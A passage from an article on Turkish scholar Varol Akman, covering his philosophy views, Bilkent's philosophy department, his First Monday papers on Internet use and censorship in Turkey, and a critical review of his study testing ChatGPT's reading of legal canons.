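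He thought postmodern philosophy failed this requirement, and that continental philosophy, the mainly German and French tradition of Martin Heidegger and Jacques Derrida, partly failed it too. Works in these traditions are open to interpretation, like poems, and cause confusion. Heidegger coined so many terms that he practically invented a language, and people ended up reading specialists to find out what he meant.

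Akman did admire some of this writing. He thought postmodernism had done interesting things for literature, and he asked whether anyone could read Derrida without being impressed. He also acknowledged that some philosophers would call his view completely wrong.

A defender of Heidegger could reply that he invented words because familiar terms such as "subject" and "consciousness" come with a picture of the mind that he wanted to question, and that is hard to do while using those terms. Heidegger is also not unusual in needing interpreters. Scholars have been explaining Aristotle for two thousand years, and Akman himself remarked that Wittgenstein, a hero of analytic philosophy, often forgot his own rules for successful communication.

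Philosophers also disagree about what philosophy is for. Moran (1998), in *The Analytic Continental Divide*, lists several views, among them that it assists the sciences, that it solves conceptual problems, and that it celebrates a way of life. Akman's requirement suits the first two much better than the third. It makes sense as a policy for a new department with eight students but is less convincing as a definition of philosophy.

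The essay suggests that the scarcity of analytic philosophy in Turkey also motivated Akman. Publishers there translated many books by Foucault, Derrida and Žižek but few by Frege, Russell or Quine. When Akman was young, in the 1970s, university students were expected to get through a Marxist primer by Georges Politzer. In his last year of high school, he came across Russell's *War Crimes in Vietnam* and was so struck by it that he wrote to Russell's peace organization for its brochures. He realized only a couple of years later that Russell had written much more important books on philosophy.

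Akman dated the history of philosophy in modern Turkey, for practical purposes, from the country's switch to the Latin alphabet eighty years earlier. Kadir Filiz's *Philosophy in Turkish*, in Philosophising In, goes back to the earliest writing in Turkic languages and includes the philosophy of the madrasas, the traditional Islamic schools. Akman's starting date suits a history of Western philosophy in Turkey better than a general history of philosophy there.

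### What Akman said of himself and of AI

Akman told the magazine that he had no degree in philosophy and had learned it by reading, thinking and using it in his research. He called his relationship with it pragmatic. His field was the philosophy of mind and language. He also found ethics interesting for what it could contribute to social problems, but he was only a professional-level reader of it.

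Akman regarded AI as engineering, because its purpose is to build something. One can't put a philosophical question straight into a program. But he agreed with John McCarthy that a program for use in the real world needs some philosophy, however simple, to make sense of what it learns.

Akman's example was a request for the salt at dinner. A few words cause another person to pass the salt, and nobody fully understands how. We therefore can't fully teach this to a robot, though trying to program one may help us understand it.

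He took much the same position on machine intelligence as in the survey, that we judge whether robots are intelligent by what they do. He said that a chess program that beats the world champion is in a sense better at chess than all of us, however much we deny it. He mentioned AI's dangers only in parentheses, while recommending Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* as an illustration of what the field involves.

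### University offices and the department since

Throughout his time as chair, Akman held a joint professorship in philosophy. Akman also lists these offices:

| Office | Years |
|---|---|
| Executive board, Faculty of Humanities and Letters | 2003–15 |
| University executive board | 2011–15 |
| University senate | 2012–13 and 2014–15 |
| Acting dean, Faculty of Humanities and Letters | 2012–13 and 2014–15 |

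Most of what is known about the founding comes from Akman himself. The main other account is *Türkiye'de bir geleneğin temsilcisi* ("The representative of a tradition in Turkey"), a 76-page history by five Bilkent students (Erdaş, Göğebakan and colleagues, 2022). They wrote it for a required course on Turkish history, so it isn't independent of the university. Like Akman, they discuss the department's link with analytic philosophy, but they also discuss the influence of a course named "Great Books", which he didn't mention in the interview.

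The department has grown and now awards doctorates. In an advertisement for a post starting in September 2026, Bilkent University said the department had 18 full-time research faculty, 16 of them from abroad, and described its orientation as "analytical, broadly understood". That orientation now allows for work on some of the philosophers Akman complained about. PhilPeople's *Department Members* lists an assistant professor who specializes in continental philosophy, including Husserl, Sartre and Heidegger.

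## What has he written about the Internet, law and ChatGPT, and where is he now?

Akman is retired. According to his CV, his professorship at Bilkent University ended in 2024. The university's web page about him still listed him as a professor in November 2025, but its *Academic Staff of Computer Engineering* list, dated 14 May 2026, doesn't include him.

According to his CV, Akman has been an associate editor of *Law, Ethics & Technology* since 2023 and joined the editorial board of *First Monday*, an online journal about the Internet, in 2002. His post at *First Monday* has presumably ended, because the journal closed with its May 2026 issue after thirty years. In *Reflections on the demise of First Monday*, Frantsvåg (2026) blames the closure on a lack of money from universities. The journal charged neither authors nor readers, and academics edited it in their spare time. In 2011 they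 handled about 490 manuscripts and published 74.

Akman's university page lists the ethical and social implications of AI in law among his interests. But his CV, which includes only a selection of his publications, lists no titles about AI risk, superintelligence or machine ethics.

### The *First Monday* papers

Akman taught a graduate course at Bilkent on the implications of the Internet and co-wrote three papers on the subject for *First Monday*.

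In *Internet in the Lives of Turkish Women* (2002), Sevdik and Akman asked what Turkish women used the Internet for. Market research had shown that most Turkish users were men, but Sevdik and Akman knew of no study of women in particular. Ayışığı Sevdik, then a master's student at Bilkent, collected questionnaires from 81 women, most of them educated and most from Ankara. Two-thirds used the Internet, mainly for e-mail, and only two women had bought anything online.

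The answers about prejudice are hard to reconcile. Of the women who used the Internet, 92% said that one could communicate there without meeting prejudice. But nearly half of them had been in chat rooms, and 83% of those women thought people treated them differently on learning that they were female. Perhaps the first answer was mostly about e-mail to people they knew. The samples are small (the 83% is about twenty women), and Sevdik and Akman warned against applying the results to Turkish women in general.

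Most of the users also wanted censorship on some issues. Three months later, Altintas, Aydin and Akman (2002) argued for much less of it in *Censoring the internet*, which examined how Turkish courts dealt with what people wrote online. Turkey had no Internet-specific law, so prosecutors drew on the Press Law, which requires every periodical to have a responsible manager and to send a copy of each issue to the local prosecutor.

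One of their two cases was the trial of Coşkun Ak, who moderated forums for the Internet provider Superonline. In May 1999 someone using the nickname "one person" posted a 24-page message in a discussion of human rights violations in Turkey. A reader warned Ak that parts of it might be criminal, but he left it up until the weekly clear-out. The prosecutor compared him to the responsible manager of a newspaper. Ak answered that a newspaper editor reads a text before it appears, while a moderator sees it only afterwards. The court sentenced him to a year for each of four institutions the message had insulted, then reduced the total to 40 months for good conduct. In November 2001 the Supreme Court overturned the ruling and asked for university experts to work out what Superonline was responsible for. The retrial was still going on when the paper came out.

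The other defendant, Emre Ersöz, was an 18-year-old high school student. After municipal security officers beat a group of blind demonstrators, he criticized the police in a forum under his real name. An anti-terror team with automatic weapons came to his home early one morning, and a court later gave him a ten-month suspended sentence.

Altintas and colleagues concluded that the state should not censor anything in advance, that officials should need a court order to demand data, and that content the law doesn't address should not count as criminal. The two well-publicized trials show where the comparison with newspapers fails, but not how common such prosecutions were. Ak's defense is weaker for the days after the warning than for the hours before it. Turkey began to regulate the Internet in 2007, and according to *Internet censorship in Turkey*, it then blocked sites including YouTube and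 Blogger as well as pornography.

In the third paper, *Following Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump* (2023), Akman and M. S. Yenimol compared the language of the two candidates' tweets from the start of the 2016 US presidential campaign to Trump's inauguration. On some measures, Clinton's tweets were slightly easier to read. They also had a higher density of the difficult words that American students memorize for the SAT, a college entrance exam. Other measures, such as the use of basic English words and the distance between grammatically linked words, showed no real difference. Akman and Yenimol suggest that campaigns might be wise to use fewer SAT words. But Clinton lost even though her tweets were more readable on some measures, and a single election between two people can't show that vocabulary mattered.

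### Testing ChatGPT on the contextual canons

In *Reading law with ChatGPT*, Akman (2024) tried to find out whether the program considers context when it interprets a law. He had worked on context since 1990, and law suited his later view of context because he considered law a social construct.

Akman took his material from *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, and Bryan Garner. It sets out 57 canons, or rules for interpreting legal texts. Akman used the fourteen contextual canons, which are rules for interpreting a phrase by the text around it. Under one, for example, every word of a statute should have some effect, and under another, a definition in the statute overrides a word's usual meaning.

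During 2023 and 2024 he reworded cases from the book and typed them into the free version of ChatGPT, which gave him GPT-3.5, although paying users already had access to OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. He reports twenty legal prompts, fifteen from real cases and five imaginary, usually one or two for each canon. He printed the part of each answer he considered most relevant and judged it himself. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, supported his work. The article appeared in a special issue of the journal he helps to edit, under a guest editor.

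Akman first asked ChatGPT some everyday questions, including what happens to a glass of water left on a kitchen table for a month. ChatGPT replied that much of the water would evaporate. No program that he and ten Hagen knew of in the 1980s could have predicted this.

The easiest canon to follow gives priority to the more specific of two conflicting rules. A sign at a park entrance bans wheeled vehicles but lets visitors walk bicycles and baby carriages along the paths. The ban alone would keep bicycles out, but the more specific rule lets them in. The ban still covers everything the exception doesn't mention, including motorbikes.

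ChatGPT's answer was that Bob couldn't enter but Claire could, and Akman agreed. The reason it gave for admitting Claire was that a tricycle "falls under the category of a bicycle", which is doubtful because a bicycle has two wheels. If a tricycle isn't a bicycle, the exception doesn't cover it and the ban applies. One could reply that whoever wrote the sign can hardly have meant to admit bicycles but not tricycles. ChatGPT's answer didn't include this argument, and Scalia in any case thought that judges should go by the plain meaning of a text rather than its author's intentions. The answer's conclusion also left out that Claire would have to walk the tricycle.

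### How good were the answers?

Akman found that ChatGPT did not depart significantly from Scalia and Garner's own assessments. He concluded that it was "exceptionally successful" in taking the contextual canons into account and should be a "go-to tool" for anyone studying or practising law.

He used no scoring rule, but one can compare the answers with what the courts decided. Akman gives the ruling in fourteen of the fifteen real cases. Two of the prompts already contain it, which leaves twelve:

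| Question | ChatGPT's printed answer | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Do doctors who live and work in their apartments keep rent protection? | Depends on the use | No |
| Can two probation terms run one after the other? | Probably | Yes |
| Can a husband appeal for a divorce if his wife's objection wasn't under oath? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it burglary if the intended crime is both a felony and a misdemeanor? | Depends on intent | No |
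| Is a purse a "case" for a pistol? | No verdict | No |
| Can a prisoner sue over mishandled belongings? | No verdict | No |
| Do two missing documents mean two fines? | Yes | Yes |
| Do injection wells count as wells that produced oil? | No | No |
| Is hiding an escaped convict a felony? | Probably | Yes |
| Must a railroad lawsuit move to the county of the accident? | Yes | No |
| Can a tenant lose an apartment over visitors' drugs? | Probably | Yes |
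| Does valid insurance excuse driving with a suspended license? | No | No |

ChatGPT gave the same answer as the court in seven cases, and some of these answers are good. In one case, a Pennsylvania statute set a penalty of $1,000 for "every such neglect or refusal". The defendant had filed neither a tax return nor a report and wanted to pay only $1,000. Based on the statute's wording, ChatGPT answered that the two omissions carried a total penalty of $2,000.

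In the railroad case, ChatGPT disagreed with the court and was probably right. A Texas statute said that an injured passenger's suit "shall" be brought in one of two counties, but the passenger had sued in a third, more than 500 miles away. A later heading called the rule "permissive". ChatGPT replied that a heading doesn't change what the statute requires. Akman was baffled that two courts had let the suit stay in the third county.

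The other four are hard to count as successes. In the burglary case, a man named Taylor broke into a building and maimed a horse. One section of a Montana statute made maiming a horse a felony, and the next made it a misdemeanor. ChatGPT answered that the conviction depended on whether Taylor had intended a felony or a misdemeanor. But he intended to maim a horse, and the question was which of the two that was under the law. The canon's solution is to enforce neither section, which ChatGPT didn't mention.

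The purse case depended on a Minnesota statute that allowed an unloaded pistol in a car if it was in a "closed and fastened case, gunbox, or securely tied package". Under the canon, the neighboring words should help show what "case" means, and they suggest something made for packing a gun. The part of ChatGPT's answer that Akman printed covers whether the purse was fastened and how dictionaries define "case", but it doesn't use the neighboring words or say who should win. Akman still treated the answer as agreeing with the court.

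The prisoner's case reached the US Supreme Court. The law that lets people sue the federal government makes an exception for property held by "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer". The prisoner argued that the last words meant only officers doing customs or excise work. He relied on a canon called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), by which general words at the end of a list cover only things like those listed.

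ChatGPT said that the canon might support the prisoner's reading, but that the Court would also examine the context and history of the law to see what Congress intended. The Court decided that the canon didn't really apply, because the phrase pairs one specific item with one general one and isn't a list. The exception therefore covered prison officers, and the prisoner lost. Akman wrote that ChatGPT had "keenly insinuated" this. It had acknowledged that Congress might have meant a broader range of officers, but it hadn't made the Court's point about the structure of the phrase. The decision was close, with four of the nine justices siding with the prisoner.

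In the bankruptcy case, a Mr. Stinson complains that a private employer he hoped to work for discriminated against him because he had once gone bankrupt. ChatGPT was asked whether a statute against discrimination "with respect to employment" extends to hiring, and replied that in many jurisdictions such statutes do. Akman doesn't give the ruling.

The US Bankruptcy Code generally allows private employers to refuse to hire someone because of a bankruptcy. It forbids government employers to "deny employment to" people for this reason, but its rule for private employers lacks those words. In *Rea v. Federated Investors* (2010), a federal appeals court took the omission as deliberate and held that private employers may refuse. Other appeals courts have agreed.

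Stinson's case illustrates the canon that one should read the whole text, because the answer depends on comparing the two rules. ChatGPT couldn't compare them because the prompt didn't include them. Akman nevertheless praised it for distinguishing between employment and hiring. That distinction came from the prompt, and ChatGPT answered that it usually makes no difference.

Akman also judged ChatGPT generously on an imaginary case of bigamy. A statute punishes anyone who, "being married", marries another person. Nobody could break it if it were read strictly, because a second marriage isn't legally valid, so "marries" has to mean "goes through a wedding". Akman wrote that ChatGPT "deftly notices" this, but in the printed answer it said only that bigamy is usually a crime and that John would need a divorce before marrying Jean.

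Akman names the canon in both prompts that contain the ruling. One is about a rider who died when her horse stepped in a trench that a company had not filled properly. A South Dakota statute protected sponsors of horse riding, horse professionals, vets and "any other person" from lawsuits over such accidents. Akman explains in the prompt that the court applied *ejusdem generis*, limited "any other person" to people involved in equine activities, and found the company liable, and he asks whether this is justifiable. ChatGPT said yes and repeated the reasoning. Akman called the answer "(arguably) a stunning piece of legal dissection".

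Akman nevertheless described his prompts as plain and free of steering. He was surprised that they worked so well and thought that prompt engineering, or wording requests to get better answers, might fade away. To test this, he would have had to try the same case in several wordings, such as the riding case with and without the court's reasoning.

He also wrote that ChatGPT appears to have no personal biases that could influence its legal assessments, but he didn't test this either. He could have run the eviction case twice, changing only the tenant's name.

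Another difficulty is that the cases may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Akman notes that this data includes case law and legal opinions, and *Reading Law* had been in print for more than ten years, so ChatGPT may have memorized some of the right answers.

Akman conceded that the work was "still frail", because he had usually tried only one or two examples for each canon and hadn't gone far into Scalia and Garner's analyses. He wanted to invent cases that resembled the old ones and see whether ChatGPT's advice stayed consistent, as he expected. Invented cases would also help with the problem of memory, because ChatGPT couldn't have read rulings on them.
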